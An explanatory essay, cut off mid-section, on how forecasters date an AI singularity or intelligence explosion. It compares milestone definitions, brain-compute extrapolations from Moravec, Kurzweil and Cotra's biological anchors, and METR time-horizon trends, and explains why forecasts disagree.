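# Forecasting when an AI singularity might come and how fast it would unfold, and why forecasters disagree

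## What do forecasts of an AI singularity predict?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than any human's begins to drive change, and beyond which present ways of predicting the future fail. Today's forecasts of it are mostly about artificial intelligence. In the usual account, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Some forecasters now expect one to begin within about a year. Others expect decades of gradual change, and some of them expect no explosion at all. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use one word for several events or quote one number from a forecast that contains many.

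### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any person could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. He did not mean the argument only as a warning, since the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. A report he wrote in 1959, which Stafforini quotes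 in a collection of passages on AI risk, already describes the explosion and leaves open whether it ends in utopia or extermination.

Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. An AI that surpassed people only at AI research would start the same process, so modern forecasters date that event separately. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the process would go. The machine can by definition make a better one, but the next improvement need not come sooner than the last or be as large. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines could keep improving machines forever while progress slowed. The equations of self-improvement are attempts to model whether progress would speed up or slow down.

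The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that this would bring about a new reality and force people to discard their old models. He saw four ways it could happen: computers could "wake up", large networks could wake up together with their users, people and computers could become very closely linked, or biological methods could improve the human brain. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, in a conversation his colleague Stan Ulam recalled about ever-accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of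 technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. A forecast of very fast economic growth is therefore not necessarily a forecast of a singularity in Vinge's sense.

Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops making sense. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future likens the singularity of astrophysics to dividing by zero. Growth has a singularity in this mathematical sense if it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never does, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the infinite series of doublings fits into two years:

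12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions this case. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's own model, capability levels off at the limits of intelligence, so the infinity at month 24 only marks where a simplified formula no longer applies, not when a machine becomes infinitely capable. An infinity can also come from how capability is measured. If AI is scored by the longest task at which it still beats a human, an AI that wins at every length scores infinity but is still a finite machine. Vinge's singularity doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

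### Timing, speed and continuity

Vinge's essay makes claims about timing, speed and continuity, any one of which could be right even if the others were wrong. It predicts that superhuman intelligence would arrive within about thirty years. The change would probably be faster than every earlier technical revolution, and Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, "or a day or two", afterwards. The event that set it off would likely surprise even the researchers involved.

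A timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Forecasts of speed predict how long take-off will last, meaning the period between AI that roughly matches human researchers and AI far beyond them. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a fast take-off as lasting days or even hours and a slow one as lasting months or years. The chapter cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who likened even a slow take-off to an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

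Continuity describes whether capability follows a smooth trend that somebody could have extrapolated or breaks from it. CeSIA calls it a measure of surprise. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. Capability that doubles in twelve months, then six, then three traces a smooth curve, and a forecaster who had fitted that curve early would find nothing unexpected in the final weeks. Progress could also be slow and discontinuous, if capability crept along for thirty years with two or three abrupt jumps from discoveries nobody foresaw. The distinction matters for safety work because, on a smooth curve, tests on today's systems provide some evidence about later, stronger ones, even if there is little time to act on the results.

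### Which event?

Forecasters used to ask when AI would reach a single milestone. The AI Futures Project uses several, each with a test that involves imagining the AI in the present day.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone is as productive at coding as the human coders would be without AI |
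| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI | On 1% of the computing power, AI matches the research judgement of a staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher; it also passes the AC test |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
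| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI does the same 95% of jobs at that level |

SAR differs from AC in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder can implement any experiment quickly, but people still decide which ones to run. At SAR they no longer need to, which completes Good's loop. The group uses the looser term AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean TED-AI. To qualify as ASI, a system must think better as well as do more thinking. Vinge had already drawn this distinction. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would produce much insight.

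Separate milestones also let forecasters distinguish timing from take-off. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy expected AC somewhat sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI somewhat later, so which of the two expected AI sooner depends on the milestone.

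The older surveys collected forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike TED-AI, this includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than humans. Someone who expects TED-AI soon but capable robots much later can therefore give dates decades apart for the two without contradiction. Wording affects forecasts even when the events look nearly identical. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should follow soon after the first. The AI Futures Project interprets such framing effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question. That seems fair, though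 some respondents may have had slow adoption in mind.

*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives more examples of forecasts that date different events. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He reports 2032 from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, and 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for full automation of remote work. The problem is worst for AGI, the vaguest term. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, adds events that are even further removed from any capability test, such as an open takeover by AI or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the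 outcome.

### How to read a date

A timeline spreads probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. An 80% range runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. The mode is the single most likely year.

Ord works through Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI as it stood in early 2026. The probability peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, because an event expected soon cannot come much earlier but can come arbitrarily late. The forecast gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Ord points out that someone told only "four years" would take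 it to mean three to five.

In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that the *Guardian* and others had compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with a newer figure from running its model once with every input at its median. That figure is a third statistic, which can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Part of the delay the newspapers reported therefore came from switching statistics. The forecasts had also moved later, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI going from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to about the start of 2035.

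Then there are conditions. A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. To get from a conditional forecast to a plain one, a reader needs two more probabilities:

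P(arrival by 2030) = P(arrival | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

In a made-up example, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall forecast is 35%. Two people who agree on everything about the technology could therefore publish different forecasts, 60% if they assume no slowdown and 35% if they account for the chance of one. The chance of a war or other catastrophe that stops AI development lowers the overall forecast in the same way.

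In November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would, it seemed, happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted the line and noted that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested. The full forecast, which thezvi reproduces, is more qualified. The group's forecasters all thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) likely to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put between 35% and 65% on AI that outdoes top experts across the board (TED-AI) arriving before 2028, so each left at least a 35% chance that it would not.

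### Evidence, model and assumptions

A forecast combines evidence, a model that turns the evidence into dates, and background assumptions, which the forecast depends on but its data do not establish. Forecasters can disagree about any of these.

Forecasters sometimes look at different evidence. Many short timelines rely on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where he finds that AI manages much shorter tasks and improves more slowly than the test-based forecasts predict. Some evidence is private. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that information he could not share pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's November 2026 report on the pace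 of progress at the company, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support METR's conclusion.

The clearest example of how the choice of model affects a forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which replaced its own forecasting model between April and December 2025. With median inputs, one version of the old model predicted that the "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to AC but somewhat more demanding, would arrive in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence. Among other corrections, the new model properly accounts for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which the old one did not.

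Forecasters who use the same model can still disagree because they choose different inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but Kokotajlo set the rate at which AI's research taste improves at 3.0 in the model's units, while Lifland at first set it at 2.1. The AI Futures Project reported that changing this value alone to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version increased the time between AC and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In the group's August 2026 update, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 and Kokotajlo stayed at 3.0. The group says that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members then use their judgement to adjust the model's output. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

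One person guessed 3.0 and another 2.1 partly because their knowledge bases differ. A knowledge base is what a forecaster brings to the question before seeing new evidence: a field, data, private information, and favourite comparisons and models. Forecasts depend heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. Vinge compared superhuman intelligence with the rise of humans among the animals, which makes a sudden and total change seem natural. Comparing AI with fast-growing industries instead suggests a plateau, since every earlier one eventually reached a plateau, as the AI Futures Project concedes. Forecasters cannot use data on AI to decide between the two comparisons, though their choice affects how they read the data.

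Ord argues that because of this variety, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Forecasters from different fields use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge, so each should allow a fair chance that someone else is closer to the truth. This advice is sound if the forecasters are dating the same event, but averaging one person's date for AC with another's for high-level machine intelligence doesn't give a meaningful forecast of either.

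## How do forecasters get a date from computing power and the human brain?

The oldest numerical method for dating human-level AI uses the human brain as its yardstick. A forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, measures how fast computing gets cheaper, and extends that trend until a machine at some chosen price matches the brain. The wait is

years = log₂(operations needed ÷ operations available) × doubling time

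The wait depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so even a large error in that estimate moves the date only moderately. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, reaching the brain's level takes about ten more doublings. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, and if the trend stops early, computing power never reaches that level.

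### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot vision programs could already do part of its job. He put the retina's output at a million detections of edges or motion, about ten times a second. A program needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion (10⁹) instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.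 Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak. The estimate also assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and simulating every neuron would take more computing power.

The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. But Moravec doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person can do, so he asked when the hardware would cost about $1,000. He noted in *Rise of the Robots* that high-end desktop computers had recently reached 10⁹ instructions a second. They needed between 16 and 17 more doublings to reach 10¹⁴. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, counting from 1998, desktflops would get there in 2031, 2023 and 2015 respectively. Moravec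 predicted the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and expected robots with such brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

He had been making forecasts of this kind since the 1970s, and he listed them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When he made it | Operations a second for a brain | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built with an Apollo-scale effort | In about ten years |
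| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but the forecast date hardly moved after the mid-1980s because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. The first two dates failed because Moravec had counted on a level of funding for the project that nobody provided.

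Vinge based his forecast largely on the same hardware trend and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts with the software, so machines would need substantially more power than a brain before anyone succeeded. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of 10¹⁰. By the formula above, that is 33 doublings, or about fifty years at 18 months each. Vinge thought that in this case the singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off first.

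The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. That covers only what each brain region does. To simulate the details of every connection he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal, which makes 10¹⁹. He argued that the growth rate of computing itself grows, and fitted this curve to twentieth-century machines:

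calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve reaches one brain, 10¹⁶, in 2023. In 2049 it reaches 10²⁶, or ten billion brains.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the singularity, needs a further step, which *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs from his book. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all living human brains, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. AI Impacts points out that the argument doesn't explain why the singularity should wait for a factor of a billion when Kurzweil expected parity in the early 2030s. His other date, 2029 for a computer that passes as human in conversation, requires software as well as hardware. Kurzweil expected the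 software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and in *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he predicted the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology, including tiny robots that could scan the brain, for around 2025. AI Impacts objects that he never compared how many years this work would take with how many the hardware would take.

As of 2026, Vinge's window has not ended and Kurzweil's two dates are still ahead. Kurzweil reaffirmed them in September, according to a Hungarian news report, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) likens superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. That comparison fits Moravec's early forecasts, but Kurzweil has not changed his dates since 2005.

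Their hardware forecasts are easier to check. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected in 2022 that one dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025. At that price, a $1,000 machine running for three years would perform about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. This conversion is rough, because the operations differ from Moravec's instructions and prices had already fallen below Cotra's forecast by 2023. But the result is within a factor of three of Moravec's 10¹⁴, so his hardware date looks about right. Kurzweil's curve gives 10¹⁷ for 2026, more than two thousand times the figure derived from Cotra's forecast.

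That miss has mattered less than one might expect, because AI made its recent progress without scanning robots or desktop computers as powerful as a brain. Developers train one very large model in a data centre and then run many copies, so they can afford to spend far more on it than on a machine that replaces one person. Moravec described this arrangement in 1998, in which supercomputers at the factory would train the programs for millions of robots, but he kept the $1,000 machine as his threshold. Later forecasters looked at the cost of training instead.

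### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra made the most influential attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 techniques, and then when somebody could pay for it. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

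She based the first estimate on the brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible. It is unclear what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six possible answers and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
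| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

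The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The raw lifetime figure was only 10²⁷ operations. She raised it and gave it little weight, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at first, and partly because it implied that models about as large as existing ones would quite likely already be transformative.

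The other four anchors take the brain's processing speed and estimate how long a model would have to learn at that speed:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon may be only as long as the sentence. A model learning to plan long projects might need months of experience to tell whether a change helped. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. It is a property of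 training, unlike the task lengths that METR measures in finished systems.

For the second estimate, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

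A simplified calculation gives almost the same answer as her full model. The medium-horizon anchor is about 38 doublings above GPT-3's 10²³. Spending that doubles every two years adds half a doubling a year, computing prices that halve every two and a half years add 0.4, and algorithms that double in efficiency every two and a half years add another 0.4. The total is 1.3 doublings a year of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, 38 doublings take 29 years, which gives a forecast of 2049.

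The full model, with all the anchors and limits on growth, gave an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 for her own forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports medians of 2090 with her conservative inputs and 2040 with her aggressive ones. She thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She thought it was too pessimistic about later decades, since researchers would probably find other routes by then.

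Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) moved her median forecast to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. Among other things, she now assumed chips two to three times as powerful, discounts of a similar size for large buyers, and better use of the hardware. Early in 2026 Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts of AI's software engineering she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

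### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

By 2026 forecasters had enough data to check most of Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses John Crox's comparison of her inputs with Epoch's figures. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, which is impressive because few people in 2020 foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled each year. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at the rate she expected, but only about two at the actual rate.

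Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classification, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise for a model that nobody has trained. Later research found that the measured pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that image classification was an easy task where the easy gains had already been made. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

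With spending, hardware and longer training runs included, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold, or 3.4 doublings, a year. At that rate, the same 38 doublings take 11 years, which gives 2031. Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's version adds a term for AI that speeds up AI research.

Such dates agree well with many current forecasts, but that doesn't confirm the anchors. The data have corrected Cotra's growth rates, but her estimate of the training requirement remains untested because nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI takes.

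### Other people's inputs

Epoch released its own model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It works like Cotra's but derives the training requirement from scaling laws instead of an estimate of the brain's computing power. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how AI models improve with more computation. With default inputs that extend past trends, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2036. Epoch did not present this as its staff's considered view.

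The Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, about several of the same inputs in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Working with the institute, Rose Hadshar put their answers into both models. For the Direct Approach, Hadshar reports these results:

| Source of inputs | Growth in spending, per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, per year | Median date | Chance by 2070 | Same group's direct answer for 2070 |
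|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 34–91% | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Tournament experts | 6–20% | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 6–11% | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

The ranges are not quite comparable because Epoch's cover 80% of the probability and the tournament's cover 90%. Spending accounts for most of the difference in dates, and algorithms account for the next largest share.

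The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date in Cotra's model to about 2090. The spending assumption again mattered most. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra's average was 2.5 years. Cotra based her estimate on what a company could gain by building a transformative model. Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some argued that the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million and that funding would become harder to get. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which developers had passed by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 still looked far too high then, but her assumption about spending growth has been much more accurate than theirs.

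When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while their inputs implied about 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach. So they rejected the models as well as the models' original inputs. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the survey counted transformative AI as arriving in a year when the world economy grows by more than 15%, while the models estimate when the necessary computation becomes available. But they also gave only a 13% chance that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, which is still far below either model's estimate.

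Their direct answers are also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100 but a 3.75% chance of it by 2070, even though the chance by the later date can't be lower. The experts were less consistent still, giving 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. The answers are therefore poor evidence of the exact odds, though they are still good evidence that the forecasters distrusted the models.

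### Does the brain say how much computation AI needs?

The main objection to this method, which dates back to Moravec's first estimate, is that the brain's computation may be a poor guide to what AI needs. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, the year in which hardware matches the brain has no special importance.

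Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a similar case against Cotra. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten compared this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920, a change that no trend in efficiency describes. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so his own timeline was shorter than Cotra's. A more recent post, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, adds that estimating the required computation is the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

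The modellers can reply that they never needed the brain to be an exact guide. Epoch describes Cotra's method, training one giant model with known techniques, as a soft upper bound, since a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Astral Codex Ten also found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using a single anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same dates as using all six. And an error in the anchor shifts the date less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold error shifts it by almost eight years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, but by only three at the rate that occurred.

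This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the requirement is a few orders of magnitude off. It doesn't answer McCarthy, because if the missing ingredient is an idea, no amount of computation will be enough without it. To answer him, the modellers have to rely on the record since 2020, which favours them. Much of the progress came from larger training runs, and Astral Codex Ten found no break by early 2026 on the scale that Yudkowsky had seemed to predict. The nearest candidate was the shift around 2024 to models that use more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's measure of training computation doesn't include.

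Her successors still project the growth of effective compute, but they no longer use the brain to estimate how much is needed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's measurements of the tasks that AI systems can already complete.

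## How do forecasters get a date from trends in what AI can do?

Once AI systems could do useful work, forecasters could measure that work directly. They plot what AI can do against time, extend the line, and see when it reaches the level they care about. The date depends mostly on which level they choose and on whether they expect the line to stay straight. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have published the most detailed forecasts of this kind, have changed their minds about both since April 2025.

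### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the three sets of tasks that METR uses. SWAA contains short pieces of computer work, HCAST contains harder software problems, and RE-Bench contains research engineering in machine learning. METR times people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

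The curve has two adjustable values, the horizon h and a slope β, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains how to estimate. It amounts to this:

odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(task length ÷ h))

A model has even odds of completing a task of length h, so h is its 50% horizon. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of failure of one to four, which the curve reaches 2.3 doublings below h. A model's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If it succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. The same model also completes some ten-hour tasks and fails some half-hour ones, so Epoch AI's description of the horizon as the longest task a model can complete is inexact.

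How long a task is depends on who does it. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal points out that METR's testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. AI's horizons would be much shorter if measured against experts doing familiar work. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that, as he understood it, METR had timed more skilled people on the longer tasks. He also noticed that a model can improve on easy tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon, because the improvement makes the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve may cross 50% sooner. He guessed that neither problem made a huge difference.

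The lack of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes. When a model passes nearly everything, the suite has few or no tasks near its 50% point, so a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to work on a task for weeks to establish that it takes that long. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether growth was still steady.

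### From a horizon to a date

The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which measured recent models on a larger set of tasks, found a similar doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. METR had suspected a speed-up in its original report, but had only six data points.

Forecasters disagree about whether the faster rate will last. One explanation for it is that around 2024 AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. A forum post on the January figures, also titled *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do. Kokotajlo found the same explanation very plausible in December 2025.

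To see how much the doubling time matters, start from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and suppose that an Automated Coder (AC) needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) = 9.3 doublings

The doublings finish in mid-2029 if each takes four months, or in late 2031 if each takes seven. If AC needs three working years instead of one, that adds 1.6 doublings, which moves the date at the four-month rate to early 2030. The example is only illustrative and assumes steady exponential growth.

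Tripling the required time horizon delays the date by only half a year here, but the requirement is uncertain by far more than a factor of three. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough for AC or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. A requirement of a hundred working years would move the faster date to the second half of 2031. Nobody has a good way to settle this, because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while much of a software engineer's job is neither.

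### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic used two methods. "Benchmarks and gaps" estimated when AI would reach the top of the RE-Bench scale, then how much longer it would take to progress to real work at an AI company. "Time horizon extension", the simpler method, extrapolated METR's trend. Most of the later argument was about this second method.

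It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, while Jurkovic required six weeks. They added a few months for the system to become cheap enough, then shortened the wait because AI would be speeding up research in the meantime. A computer repeated the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates. Each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability to exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve,

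time for n doublings = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

However many doublings are needed, the total never exceeds ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months here, when the curve reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. Long before that date, the curve also makes the choice of requirement much less important. With a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaving out the other adjustments, the two requirements give these waits:

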